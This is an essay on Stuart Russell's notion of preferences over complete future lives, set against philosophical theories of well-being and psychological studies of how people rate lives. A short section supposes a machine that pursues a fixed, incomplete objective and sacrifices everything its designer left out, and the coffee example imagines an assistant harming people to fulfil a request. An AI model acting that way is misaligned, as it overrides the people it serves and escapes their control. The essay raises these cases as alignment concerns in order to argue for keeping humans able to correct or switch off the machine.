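# Preferences over whole future lives, and minds whose parts want different things

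## What is a preference over a whole future life?

A whole-life preference is a preference between two complete future lives that the same person might lead. It covers everything the person cares about, including their own health, work and companionship, and what happens to their children, to strangers and to the world after they die. Philosophers have long used comparisons between possible lives to define what is good for a person. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses them to specify what a machine that serves a person should aim for.

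Both uses treat the person as one chooser. But people often have conflicting desires, and some theories of mind divide a person into subsystems that may have their own preferences. If these subsystems disagree about which life is best, it is not obvious whose answer counts as the person's, or that the person has one. How serious this problem is depends on the details of the model, and Russell's version requires more than it first appears to.

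### Two films

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing a future life they might lead in enough detail to count as a virtual experience of it. He claims that at the end "you could say which you prefer, or express indifference".

He offers this to explain the idea that an adult has "roughly consistent preferences over future lives". He claims that these preferences are in decent order even though people often don't act rationally. People cannot even find the right moves on a chessboard, which is tiny and has clear rules, and a life involves, by his count, about twenty trillion choices of how to move one's muscles.

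Nobody could run the experiment, as Russell says himself in an endnote. People choose between brief summaries of their futures and never get to savour the futures first. He does suggest that the films might run in compressed form, and that in many cases a clear preference would emerge long before every detail was in place. One can also idealise the choice more fully, by giving the viewer unlimited time and every aid to seeing what each life contains. Call the choice under those generous conditions the idealised comparison. (What so much time and help would really let a person know is a hard question of its own.)

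It matters to Russell that these preferences extend to anything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, and that they belong to that person. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels prints Russell's reply to the worry that humanity has no agreed set of values to give a machine. Russell answered that nobody he knows in the field wants to install such a set. He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, using billions of separate models if necessary. He also avoids the word "values" because it suggests principles for resolving moral dilemmas, whereas he means the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise".

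### Why the object is a whole life

Preferences over whole lives matter even when someone makes a small request. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell describes such a request as "a little local manifestation" of a much larger preference structure. Someone who asks for coffee wants it, but not if the assistant has to kill someone, empty a bank account or walk 300 miles across a desert to get it. Any human assistant understands these limits. Similarly, a passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport may want to go somewhere else on hearing that their child is in an emergency room.

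The examples point to a general reason for comparing whole lives: only complete futures leave out nothing that could reverse the preference. A preference for coffee over no coffee holds while the rest of life stays roughly the same, but reverses if enough of it changes. Similarly, which of two jobs a person prefers may depend on who lives nearby, and which of two ways of spending a decade they prefer may depend on what comes after it.

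Russell reaches the same conclusion by considering the person who chooses. He imagines Alice, who is about to leave high school, and a careers counsellor who offers her a choice between "librarian" and "coal miner". Alice may reasonably say that she does not know. She may be unsure how she would like coal dust compared with book dust, how to make the best of either career, or whether the local mine will stay open. A film of each life would resolve the last two uncertainties by showing what happened, and a virtual experience of living it would resolve the first. Russell therefore treats choices between labels alone as indirect evidence of a person's preferences, not as the preferences themselves.

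The word "life" is slightly misleading here, because a person ranks whole futures of the world, each of which includes their own life. Russell holds that people's preferences extend to the lives of their children and grandchildren, and of others now living or still to come. On his account, a life of self-denial in the service of other people is not irrational, because altruism just means giving their well-being substantial weight when evaluating a future. A film that ended at the viewer's funeral would leave out some of what the viewer cares about.

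### From answers to a ranking

Suppose that Harriet, Russell's name for the human in many of his examples, is comparing three future lives. Here, each life is described in a sentence instead of shown in a film.

- **Life A:** She works as a librarian in her home town, sees her parents every week and dies at eighty-four.
- **Life B:** She works in the mine, pays her sister's way through medical school and retires early with bad lungs.
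- **Life C:** She cooks on cargo ships, sees forty countries and loses touch with her family.

Harriet *prefers* B to A if, having seen both in full, she would rather have B. She is *indifferent* between them if she would just as soon have one as the other. The model assumes that her preferences are *complete*, which means that for any two options she either prefers one or is indifferent. It therefore excludes a viewer who watches both films and can't reach any judgment, because having no judgment is different from being indifferent.

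Preferences are *transitive* if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Russell illustrates intransitive preferences with a diner who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Whichever pizza a robot waiter brings, the diner would prefer one of the others. A proper ranking also requires indifference to be transitive, so someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C.

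Three lives make three pairs, and each pair allows three answers (the one, the other, or indifference), so Harriet can complete the test in 27 ways. Transitivity rules out 14 of them, eight because they break the rule for preference and six because they break the rule for indifference. The other 13 are rankings. The film test, as Russell words it, guarantees an answer for every pair, but it doesn't guarantee that the answers form a ranking, and he relies on the word "consistent" for that.

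If the answers do fit together, numbers can represent them. A *utility function* assigns numbers to options, with higher numbers for preferred options. For a finite set of lives, we can build one by counting. One life *matches* another if Harriet prefers it to the other or is indifferent between them. Each life's score is the number of lives in the set that it matches, including itself. If she ranks B first, A second and C last, then B scores 3, A scores 2 and C scores 1.

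The recipe works for any two lives x and y. If she prefers x to y, then by transitivity x matches every life that y matches, so x scores at least as high. But x also matches itself, and y does not match x, so x scores strictly higher. If she is indifferent between x and y, transitivity makes them match the same lives, so they score the same. Completeness guarantees that every pair falls under one of these cases. If her preferences ran in a circle, no recipe could work, because a life would need a higher number than itself.

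The set of lives is of course enormous. If each of twenty trillion choices had only two alternatives, the number of possible courses of action would run to about six trillion digits. It would still be finite, so the argument would go through, although nobody could write out the scores. (If lives can differ by continuous amounts the set is infinite, counting no longer works, and a utility function needs a further technical condition.)

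These numbers represent only the order of Harriet's ranking, so 100, 2 and 1 would work just as well as 3, 2 and 1. They don't show whether she thinks B is slightly better than A or incomparably better.

### Lives with probabilities attached

Real choices do not guarantee a particular life. Russell's endnote treats the choice between librarian and coal miner as a choice between two probability distributions over complete futures, assuming in each case that the chooser will act as well as possible from then on. Decision theorists call such an option a *lottery*, meaning a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell (2022) defines human objectives, in technical terms, as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures".

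The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s what follows from orderly preferences among lotteries. Their theory requires preferences among lotteries to be complete and transitive, and to meet some further conditions. Russell explains one called monotonicity. If two lotteries can yield only B or C, and Harriet prefers B to C, she prefers the lottery that gives B the higher probability. The usual modern statement of the theorem relies mainly on two other conditions, and monotonicity follows from the full set of conditions.

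*Continuity* requires that if Harriet prefers B to A and A to C, then for some probability p below 1, she is indifferent between having A for sure and a lottery that gives B with probability p and C otherwise. So no life is so good or so bad that she would ignore the odds of getting it.

*Independence* requires that if she prefers lottery A to lottery B, she also prefers a mixture of A and a third lottery C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions. Both mixtures contain the same share of C, so adding it should not change her preference.

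Anyone who meets all these conditions has a utility function with a stronger property than the scores above: they prefer whichever lottery has the higher *expected utility*, which is the average utility of its possible lives, weighted by their probabilities. The function is fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

We can measure the strength of a preference by using gambles. We set the utility of C at 0 and of B at 1. If Harriet is indifferent between A for certain and an 80 percent chance of B (with C otherwise), her utility for A is 0.8. Another woman with the same ranking might be indifferent at 10 percent, which makes her utility for A 0.1. If both are offered a choice between A and a coin toss between B and C, which has an expected utility of 0.5, Harriet chooses A and the other woman chooses the toss. We could not have found this difference by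 asking them only to rank the films, because both prefer B to A and A to C.

Russell tried a version of this on his graduate students, asking what chance of a billion dollars would make them give up a guaranteed ten million. They said around 50 percent. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, a billion dollars therefore had about twice the utility of ten million for them, although it is a hundred times as much money.

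A person might be able to rank any two films and still have no settled view about odds, so the 2022 phrase requires more than the 2019 films do. People also depart from the axioms in practice. Russell cites a decision problem devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, in which people appear to do so consistently, and says that he does not wish to defend utility theory as a formal model of human behaviour. Russell's model still concerns the preferences underneath that behaviour, and it conflates three claims about them that could be true or false separately.

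### Three claims in one model

Russell first claims that the preferences exist. He compares them to a taste for durian, a fruit that some people find sublime and others compare to sewage. He had deliberately never tried it, so he did not know whether he would like it, but he assumed there was a fact of the matter and that comparing his DNA with that of durian lovers might help uncover it. He thinks the choice between two films likewise has an answer, "based on who you are now". The analogy works well to show that people can have preferences they do not know about, but it is weaker evidence that they have one for every pair of lives. A person's reaction to a fruit depends on a palate they already have, and it is much less clear that anything already present in Harriet settles whether she prefers the mine or the ships.

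The second claim, that the idealised comparison would reveal the preferences, could fail even if the first holds. Perhaps forty years of virtual mining would change Harriet, so that she reported the preference she had after watching the film rather than the one she had before. Russell has a partial defence, because he ties preferences to choices in general. In his view, a preference that made no difference to any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless to talk about. But if everyday choices are only evidence of a preference, the preference itself seems to consist in the choice between the films. The second claim is then easy to defend, but the first means only that the viewer would give a definite answer.

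The third claim is that the preferences form one ranking. Even if Harriet has a definite preference about every pair of lives, and the films reveal each preference faithfully, her preferences might still form a cycle. She might prefer the library to the ships, the ships to the mine, and the mine to the library. This is easy to imagine in a divided mind, since one part of her might prevail when she chooses between the library and the ships, and another when she chooses between the ships and the mine.

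Russell holds these views tentatively. He qualifies "consistent" with "roughly", calls the notion of a preference an idealisation that fails to match reality in several ways, and adopts it as a working assumption to re-examine later. He also has a weaker claim to fall back on, that adults can at least recognise a catastrophic future when it is spelled out to them.

### What the machine needs

In what Russell calls the standard model of artificial intelligence, the designer gives a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks this works only while machines are weak, because nobody can write down everything that matters, and a capable machine with an incomplete objective will sacrifice whatever the designer left out. He therefore proposes three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they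 are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The uncertainty keeps the person in control, because a machine that may be wrong about what Harriet prefers has a reason to let her switch it off. Her reaching for the switch is evidence that it is doing something she does not want.

Each principle assumes something about preferences. Uncertainty about Harriet's preferences makes sense only if she has some, and learning about them from her behaviour makes sense only if her choices, actual or imagined, are evidence of what she prefers. Maximising requires a ranking. Russell's paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes the mathematical version, a game in which, in the basic case, the human knows the payoff function and the robot does not. The robot starts with a probability for each function that might be the human's and revises these probabilities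 as the two interact.

If Harriet's preferences are circular, no function on the robot's list can represent all of them. Russell accepts this, and says that a robot can satisfy only the consistent part of what a person prefers. He adds that the diner with circular preferences among three pizzas may still prefer any of them to no pizza.

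## Why rank whole lives instead of adding up moments or separate wishes?

In Russell's film test, a person gives a single verdict on each pair of complete lives. It would be easier to score the parts of each life, add up the scores and compare the totals, but the totals sometimes favour lives that hardly anyone would choose. This happens whether the parts are desires, scored by whether the person gets what they want, or moments, scored by how well the person is doing at the time.

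### Adding up desires

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes two ways of using desires to define what is good for a person. A *summative* theory counts all of someone's desires about their own life. Each fulfilled desire gets a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, with larger numbers for more intense desires, and the best life has the highest net total. A *global* theory counts only preferences about a whole life, or about some part of a life considered as a whole.

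Parfit then imagines making an offer to someone, call her Harriet, who accepts a summative theory. He will inject her with an addictive drug, and from then on she will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it would become very painful if she went an hour without fulfilling it. He will give her ample supplies, so that will never happen. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of her days will go on as before.

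Harriet would rather not become an addict, and if Parfit goes ahead she will always regret it. But her reasons are fairly mild. She dislikes the thought of being addicted to anything, and she would have to remember to carry the drug around. Suppose that each morning's desire for the drug has a strength of 10, and that her wish to be free of it has a strength of 2 and is counted once a day. Over forty years, or about 14,600 mornings, she would have 146,000 units of fulfilled desire and 29,200 units of frustrated desire. That is a net gain of 116,800, so a summative theory implies that Parfit has benefited her enormously.

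He considers repairing the theory by ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have. This would exclude the morning cravings, but it would also imply that great pain can't be bad for anyone. Someone in agony intensely wants not to be in that state, and would prefer not to have that desire, since on Parfit's account a state that nobody minded being in would not be painful.

A global theory handles the case without modification. Harriet prefers the life without the drug, both before and after the injection. The theory doesn't count her morning desires separately, because she already took them into account when she compared the two lives. Someone who looks at the life as a whole can see that the drug only creates desires and then satisfies them, which raises the total.

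In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood defends summative theories and doubts that Harriet's case is possible. It is hard to imagine someone who strongly wants something, knows it is happening, and still wants it as it happens, yet gets no pleasure from it. Parfit's own theory of pleasure ties it to wanting an experience while one has it. If Harriet's drug injections are pleasant after all, she resembles a person who has come to love morning coffee and never runs out. Her wish to be free of the drug would then be like the guilt about innocent pleasures that a severe religious upbringing can cause.

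This is a good reply to the case as Parfit wrote it, but it depends on Harriet knowing that she is getting what she wants. Suppose that every morning the drug instead made her want a clerk abroad, whom she will never meet, to write her name in a ledger. The clerk always does, but Harriet never hears about it. She gets no pleasure, yet a sum that counts every desire about her life would apparently still include 14,600 large benefits for her.

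Heathwood also finds the word "global" obscure. The hope of becoming a philosopher is a big one, but it isn't about a whole life, and a single injection is also a part of a life that someone can consider as a whole. If preferences about parts count, the morning desires may count again too. Whole-life preferences avoid this problem because they are always about complete lives, but they cover more than Parfit wanted. He imagines feeling sympathy for a stranger with a supposedly fatal disease, who later recovers without his ever knowing. He denies that the recovery makes his own life go better. Harriet can take the stranger's recovery into account when she ranks futures, so the life she ranks highest need not be the one that is best for her.

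### Fifty good years or an endless drab life

Parfit gives another case against adding up. He imagines choosing between fifty years of extremely high quality, full of love and achievement, and an indefinitely long life that is always barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If an excellent year is worth 100 and a drab year is worth 1, the drab life has the higher total once it lasts more than 5,000 years. Parfit would prefer the fifty years, which is partly why he rejects summative theories.

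Heathwood defends the sum by moving from the fifty excellent years to the drab life in small steps. A hundred years that are each about 95 percent as good seem clearly better than the fifty. Two hundred years that are each 95 percent as good as those seem better still, and so on down to the drab life. Since "better than" is transitive, the drab life must be better than the fifty excellent years.

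If we add up moments, every step multiplies the total by 1.9, so every step is an improvement. Someone who ranks whole lives can refuse a step. Harriet can't approve every step and also keep Parfit's preference, because her preferences would then be circular. She has to accept the drab life or refuse a step somewhere. Refusing is not absurd if extra centuries matter less and less to her. At some point she might not accept a 5 percent drop in quality in return for doubling a life that had already lasted thousands of years.

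The early steps are also much easier to judge than the late ones. If a drab year is worth a hundredth of an excellent one, the series needs about ninety steps, and the final life lasts roughly 6 × 10²⁸ years. Heathwood cites the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who accepted the repugnant conclusion and thought people resist it partly because they can't imagine such stretches of time. That seems right, but people who can't imagine the last life can't imagine the one before it either, so their confidence in the late steps is as suspect as their resistance to the conclusion.

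### Adding up moments

The other kind of sum runs over moments. If a life has *n* periods and *vₜ* is how well the person fares in period *t*, the additive formula is

V = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

A short life with periods worth 3, 5 and 7 has the same total, 15, as one with periods worth 7, 5 and 3. Addition ignores order, so summing the periods cannot rank the improving life above the declining one.

Ordinary discounting makes matters worse for anyone who prefers improvement. It multiplies the value of each period by a factor *d*, below 1, for every period of delay:

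V = v₁ + dv₂ + d²v₃ + …

With *d* at 0.9, the improving life is worth 3 + 4.5 + 5.67 = 13.17, and the declining life is worth 7 + 4.5 + 2.43 = 13.93. For any *d* between 0 and 1, the declining life is worth 4(1 − *d*²) more than the improving one, because discounting gives more weight to what comes earlier.

We could instead give later periods more weight. If *d* is 1.1, the improving life scores 16.97 and the declining one 16.13. Or we could keep the plain sum and add a bonus for the trend, say half the difference between the last period and the first. The improving life then scores 17 and the declining one 13. But this bonus is also a form of weighting, because it counts the first period at half its value and the last at one and a half times its value. Either way, enough extra happiness early on would make up for any decline.

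### Ladders, chutes and lottery tickets

David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* (1991) that no such adjustment can work. He compares two lives like the sequences above. One starts with deprivation and a troubled youth, and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by disasters and a miserable old age. We can suppose that every moment in one matches an equally good or bad moment in the other. Most people, he thinks, would still judge the improving life to be better. He thinks this judgement is at least reasonable, which is all his argument needs, because the judgement could be dismissed out of hand if well-being were additive.

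He adds that nobody who has read the childhood chapters of a biography thinks the subject is already "fifteen years to the good". This is less convincing, because many people think later misfortune can't take away a happy childhood.

The philosopher Michael Slote had described a similar pair of politicians, one who gains power late and dies in office and one who gains it young and loses it for good. Slote concluded that goods count for more when they come late in life. Velleman tests this by imagining a politician who knows only that his life will contain ten years of success, and who must choose whether to have them in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent, but would care much more if he learned that the late success would follow a slow rise, or that the early success would come just before a collapse. For Velleman, what matters is whether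 the good years complete a rise or precede a fall.

Even knowing whether a life gets better or worse over time doesn't settle how good it is as a whole. Suppose a politician toils for years without success, then either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires early, and is equally well off from then on. Both lives have the same levels of well-being in the same order, but the election victory rewards his earlier toil, while the lottery win makes it unnecessary. Similarly, ten troubled years of marriage may become the foundation for happiness with the same partner, or they may be wasted if the couple divorces and happiness comes immediately with somebody else.

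Velleman adds a second desire to the marriage case, because a summative theorist might otherwise explain it by saying that divorce frustrates the desire to make the first marriage work. Throughout the bad years, the person now also has an equally strong but idle wish to start afresh with someone else. Each ending fulfils one desire and frustrates the other, and Velleman still prefers the ending in which the effort to save the marriage succeeds. If he is right, a formula that uses only a list of numbers, even an ordered list, leaves out something that can affect the value of a life.

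### What an additive theorist can say

An additive theorist can reply that people fail to imagine the cases as described. They may assume that misery in old age is worse than misery in childhood, or forget that a real improving life also contains more hope and fewer regrets, which would raise its total. Velleman answers that people who prefer the improving life would, if asked, simply say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. But people's explanations of their own preferences are not very reliable, so this is weak evidence against the additive theorist's reply.

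A more ambitious reply is to include the relations between events in the values of the moments. The year of the election victory could get a higher score because it rewards earlier effort, and the sum would then match the value of the whole life. But nobody could score that year without already knowing the rest of the life, which would make the adding redundant. Velleman also objects that this misrepresents how well people fare at the time. We don't say that someone's youth was less hard because their ambitions came true at fifty.

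The best-known principle on the additive side is *temporal neutrality*, which requires equal concern for all parts of a life. David Brink's *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010) traces it to Adam Smith and later to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that we have no reason to care more about one moment than another merely because it comes earlier or later. We may still discount a distant benefit because it is less certain. The usual rationale for neutrality is compensation, since someone who has a tooth filled today to avoid worse pain next year benefits from their own sacrifice. Someone who suffers purely for another's benefit is not compensated, so many philosophers accept trading harms against benefits within a life but reject it between lives.

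Sidgwick's principle of temporal neutrality is a serious objection to discounting later goods, and to giving them extra weight merely because they are later, but not to Velleman's view. Brink notes that a person can be equally concerned about every part of their life and still want the good parts to come last, if an upward path makes the whole life better. He finds this claim about upward paths coherent but doesn't endorse it. Sidgwick's principle rules out caring about dates for their own sake, but leaves open whether the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments.

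### Cold water

The additive theorist's remaining option is to treat the preference for improvement as a flaw in how people judge sequences. An experiment by Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, provides some evidence for this. They asked 32 male students to put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the hand stayed in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand did the same, then stayed in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials and the hand used for each. They told the students at the outset to expect three trials, and after the second they let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

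The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus more, but 22 of the 32 students chose it. On a discomfort meter that ran from 0 to 14, the average reading after 60 seconds was about the same in both trials (8.44 and 8.34), and it fell by 2.65 points during the long trial's extra half minute. Students who felt a clear drop were more likely to choose the long trial. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no improvement. The researchers repeated the experiment without the meter, in case it had drawn attention to the ending, and 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

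Kahneman and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people judge an episode roughly by averaging its worst and last moments, with little regard for how long it lasted. In earlier work they describe, people judged a series of discomfort ratings 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The average of the worst and last ratings is 8 for the shorter series and 6 for the longer one.

The same rule, applied to good things, produces a preference for improving lives. If we average the best and last periods, the sequence 3, 5, 7 scores 7 and the sequence 7, 5, 3 scores 5. Someone who used this shortcut would favour improvement even if they had no view about effort, reward or the story of a life. So the preference for improving lives is not, by itself, good evidence for Velleman's view.

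### The James Dean effect

The shortcut and the sum can move in opposite directions when we add a period. If we add one worth 4 to the sequence 3, 5, 7, the total rises from 15 to 19, but the average of best and last falls from 7 to 5.5. In three studies reported in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) tested additions of this kind by asking people to rate whole lives from brief written accounts. People rated a wonderful life higher when it ended abruptly than when it went on for some additional, mildly pleasant years. The researchers named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at twenty-four. People also rated a terrible life higher when some moderately bad years were added to the end.

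Participants paid little attention to duration in all three studies, so the length of a life affected their ratings less than it would have if they had added up the years. But neglect of duration can't be the whole explanation, because the effects were weaker when the moderately intense years came in the middle of the life. If participants had simply averaged over all the years, the order would have made no difference.

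Whether order *ought* to count is another question, and here the experiments differ. The students in the cold-water study seem to have made a mistake. None of them mentioned an advantage of the long trial that made the extra pain worthwhile, and on average they wrongly remembered it as less cold at its coldest. One muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. Velleman's two lives are different, because neither is the other with extra misery added.

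The James Dean ratings are harder to classify. Velleman compares deciding when to die to deciding how to end a story, and thinks a person may reasonably turn down a few more good weeks. Perhaps some raters thought the mild years would be an anticlimax that spoiled the life. It seems more likely that many of them just weren't thinking about the years, given how little length affected their ratings. One could test this by telling raters that one life is the other plus some pleasant years, and asking whether they would give those years up. If they still preferred the shorter life, that would be evidence that they cared about the ending; if not, they had probably neglected the duration.

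A later study, *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (Rozin and Stellar, 2009), comes closer to Velleman's concern with meaning. Rozin and Stellar note that most work on endings had varied how pleasant they were, not what they meant, and they argue that events after death act much like endings. Such an event can change whether someone's life's work succeeded, which gives a reason to rate the life differently. But ratings of happiness shifted too, and since an event after death cannot change how happy someone was, some of the effect looks like a mistake.

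### What the ranking buys, and its price

Adding up moments or desires always gives a ranking of whole lives, but many rankings of whole lives can't be produced this way. Harriet can prefer a life that improves to one that declines, prefer rewarded effort to a lucky windfall, or reject the endless drab life. She can also care about none of this and rank lives by their totals. If her preferences are orderly enough, a utility function can still represent them by giving each complete life a number, which doesn't have to be built up from the life's parts.

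A drawback of this freedom is that a whole-life ranking can represent a mistake as faithfully as a considered preference. Someone who forgets about duration will still give an answer after watching two films, and the answer won't show the oversight. Velleman also denies that the view from the whole life always takes priority. He thinks that people live both through successive moments and as the protagonists of whole lives, and that what is good for them at a moment matters in its own right. The extra half minute of cold water hurts while it lasts, however good the episode looks afterwards. He also thinks a cow, which can't conceive of its life as a whole, has no interest in which sequence of moments it gets. If so, a whole-life ranking can't be used to compare those sequences for the cow, whereas adding up the moments would at least give an answer.

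The ranking is also much more complicated. Suppose a life lasts eighty years and each year is at one of ten levels of quality. The additive formula needs only ten numbers, one for each level, while an unrestricted ranking has to place 10⁸⁰ sequences, and even these leave out the difference between the election and the lottery ticket. With the sum, we could find out how bad a year in the mine is for Harriet and use the answer in any life that contained one, but with the ranking we would also have to know whether the wages put her sister through medical school.

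## What would unlimited time and visual aids let a person know?

Ranking whole lives takes a great deal of knowledge. Harriet can't judge a year in the mine without knowing what her wages paid for, and in ordinary life she has to choose long before she finds out. In the idealised comparison, she has this knowledge by stipulation, along with unlimited time and visual aids. Philosophers have made similar stipulations for well over a century to define what is good for a person. The resulting views, called *full-information* theories, hold roughly that what is good for someone is what they would want if they knew everything relevant.

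If Harriet wants to drink a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water, her desire is a poor guide to what is good for her, and learning what is in the glass would remove it. One more fact might also remove her desire to work in the mine. However, the theories disagree about how much she should know, and about whether the better-informed Harriet is choosing for herself or advising someone else.

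### Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton

In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 trace the idea back at least to Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). (CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.) Sidgwick considered defining a person's future good on the whole as what they would desire now if they accurately foresaw, and could adequately imagine, all the consequences of every course open to them.

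The definition idealises a person's foresight and imagination, but the desires are still the ones they would have at the time of choosing. On this definition, Harriet's good is what she would want at eighteen if she foresaw her sister's medical degree and her own ruined lungs. Sidgwick found it odd to suppose that people mean anything so elaborate when they talk about someone's good. He preferred to define a person's good as what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason.

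The American philosopher Richard Brandt required less knowledge but more repetition in a process he called *cognitive psychotherapy*, which Velleman (1988) describes in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*. A person repeatedly and vividly goes over relevant information drawn from the science of their day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Some desires survive this and others fade. Brandt described the process as "value-free reflection", since nobody tells the person what to want. He defined a thing as good if the person would desire it afterward.

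Suppose Harriet dreads the sea because an uncle once told her, wrongly, that most ships' cooks drown. If going over the accident figures would gradually remove her dread, the dread was irrational. The preference that counts here is the one she would have after going over them. But she still couldn't foresee her future, because there is no publicly accessible evidence from which she could learn whether the local mine will stay open for thirty years.

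Brandt wanted his test to "keep some touch with reality", so he counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated rehearsal of the facts would actually weaken it. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper objects that what "would actually" happen in a therapy nobody has undergone is still only hypothetical. That is true of every theory of this kind, but the objection isn't decisive, since we accept many hypothetical claims, such as that a glass would break if someone dropped it. A more awkward result for Brandt is that his test would count Harriet's dread as rational if it survived any number of accident figures.

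In 1986, Peter Railton distinguished the person who has the information from the person who benefits from it. Don Loeb quotes Railton's definition in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995). A person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and free of errors in reasoning. So the fully informed Harriet acts as an adviser, and the actual Harriet's good is what this adviser wants for her.

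Someone who wants to go to the cinema should look up when the performance starts. A fully informed version of her already knows, so she has no desire to look it up, but she would still advise the uninformed version to do so. A view based on her advice rather than her own desires therefore avoids the silly result that the uninformed version need not look it up. Connie Rosati later called such views *ideal adviser* theories.

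Russell's two films are closer to Sidgwick than to the others. They show what happens in each life, which requires foresight that Brandt's patient doesn't have, and the viewer says which life she prefers instead of advising a less informed self. The films also have several of the problems that philosophers found in the older theories, of which length is not the worst.

### Eighty years for two films

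Two films that each cover forty years take eighty years to watch at normal speed. If Harriet started at twenty-five, she would finish at 105. Russell suggests compressing the films. At a thousand times normal speed, she would finish in about a month, but each filmed day would last under a minute and a half, and a ten-minute conversation would last 0.6 seconds.

It would take far longer to compare all the lives open to her. Suppose, very conservatively, that her life depends on ten yes-or-no choices a year. Over forty years she makes 400 choices, which gives

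2⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible lives.

She could look for her favourite by watching one life at a time and remembering the best so far. At forty years each, this would take about 10¹²² years, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. Ranking all the lives with an efficient sorting method would take roughly 400 comparisons per life, or about 10¹²³ altogether, and the method only works if her preferences are transitive. To check that she never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, she would have to compare every pair, which is about 3 × 10²⁴⁰ comparisons.

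Stipulating unlimited time removes these obstacles, but it doesn't give Harriet unlimited memory. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so she could not store a record of every life even if each record took up a single atom. The search for a favourite avoids this problem because she needs to remember only two lives at once, but its result depends on her judging the last life by the same standard as the first.

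The model could still be useful despite the huge number of possible lives. Russell puts the number of positions in the board game Go at 10¹⁷⁰, far more than the number of lives in this example. Programs learned to beat the world champion without examining most of those positions because positions resemble one another, as many lives do. If each of Harriet's 400 choices had a value that didn't depend on the others, 400 comparisons would be enough to find the best life.

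But whole-life preferences allow one choice to change the value of another, and nobody can tell in advance which choices will interact. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, an online summary of *Human Compatible* by a worried reader, argues that even the most powerful computer we can imagine could not choose among all the possible futures in full physical detail, so it would have to leave things out, and it isn't clear where to start. A good summary of a life keeps whatever would affect the person's preference, so to write one for Harriet, we would already have to know a lot about what she prefers.

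### A graph, a film and a letter

With enough time, Harriet could see everything about two lives, but someone would still have to decide how to show it to her. Velleman objects to Brandt that the same facts can influence a person's desires differently depending on the medium in which she represents them, and that telling her to represent them vividly doesn't single out one medium.

In Life B, Harriet works in the mine, which damages her lungs. A graph could show her breathing capacity falling by half before she is sixty. A film could show her stopping for breath on the stairs every evening. A letter from her sister could mention the damage in one sentence, after two pages about her patients. All three could be accurate, and Harriet might still refuse the mine after watching the film but choose it after reading the letter. More vividness could make this problem worse, because some things,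 such as a cough, are much easier to make vivid than others, such as the absence of a debt.

One could answer Velleman by counting only preferences that survive a change of medium. If Harriet prefers the library whether she reads about the two lives, watches them or hears about them from a friend, we can be fairly confident that the medium isn't responsible. Unlimited time is a real help here, because she can go through as many versions as she likes. I suspect — and so would most people who have changed their minds after seeing a photograph — 

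that the versions would sometimes disagree, and this answer then leaves Harriet without a verdict on a pair of lives where the model requires one.

A bolder answer gives priority to one medium, the experience of living the life. John Rawls wanted people to choose a plan of life after reviewing "what it would be like to carry out these plans", and Russell describes his films as virtual experiences. But even if Harriet lived through a perfect simulation of Life C, in which she cooks on cargo ships, she would not learn how her parents fared after she lost touch with them, or what happened to anyone after she died. Whole-life preferences cover these things too. She therefore needs to see each life from the outside as well as the inside, and Velleman's objection applies again to how someone combines the two views.

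### Durian and daughters

The inside view matters because some things are hard to learn without it. Before Russell tried durian, he could have watched hundreds of people eat it and read everything about its chemistry without finding out how it would taste to him. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the same fruit in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what it is like, which they could learn only by having it. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes the person's deepest preferences or their sense of who they are. A first taste of durian is normally only epistemically transformative, while having a child is often both.

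Suppose Harriet has a daughter in Life A. An ordinary film would show her the sleepless nights and the school concerts, but not what it is like to love that particular child. A virtual experience could include the love, just as it could include the taste of durian. But the love would also change what she wants. By the end, she might prefer a life with her daughter to almost anything else. If she had experienced Life C instead, she might have become just as attached to her freedom and her shipmates.

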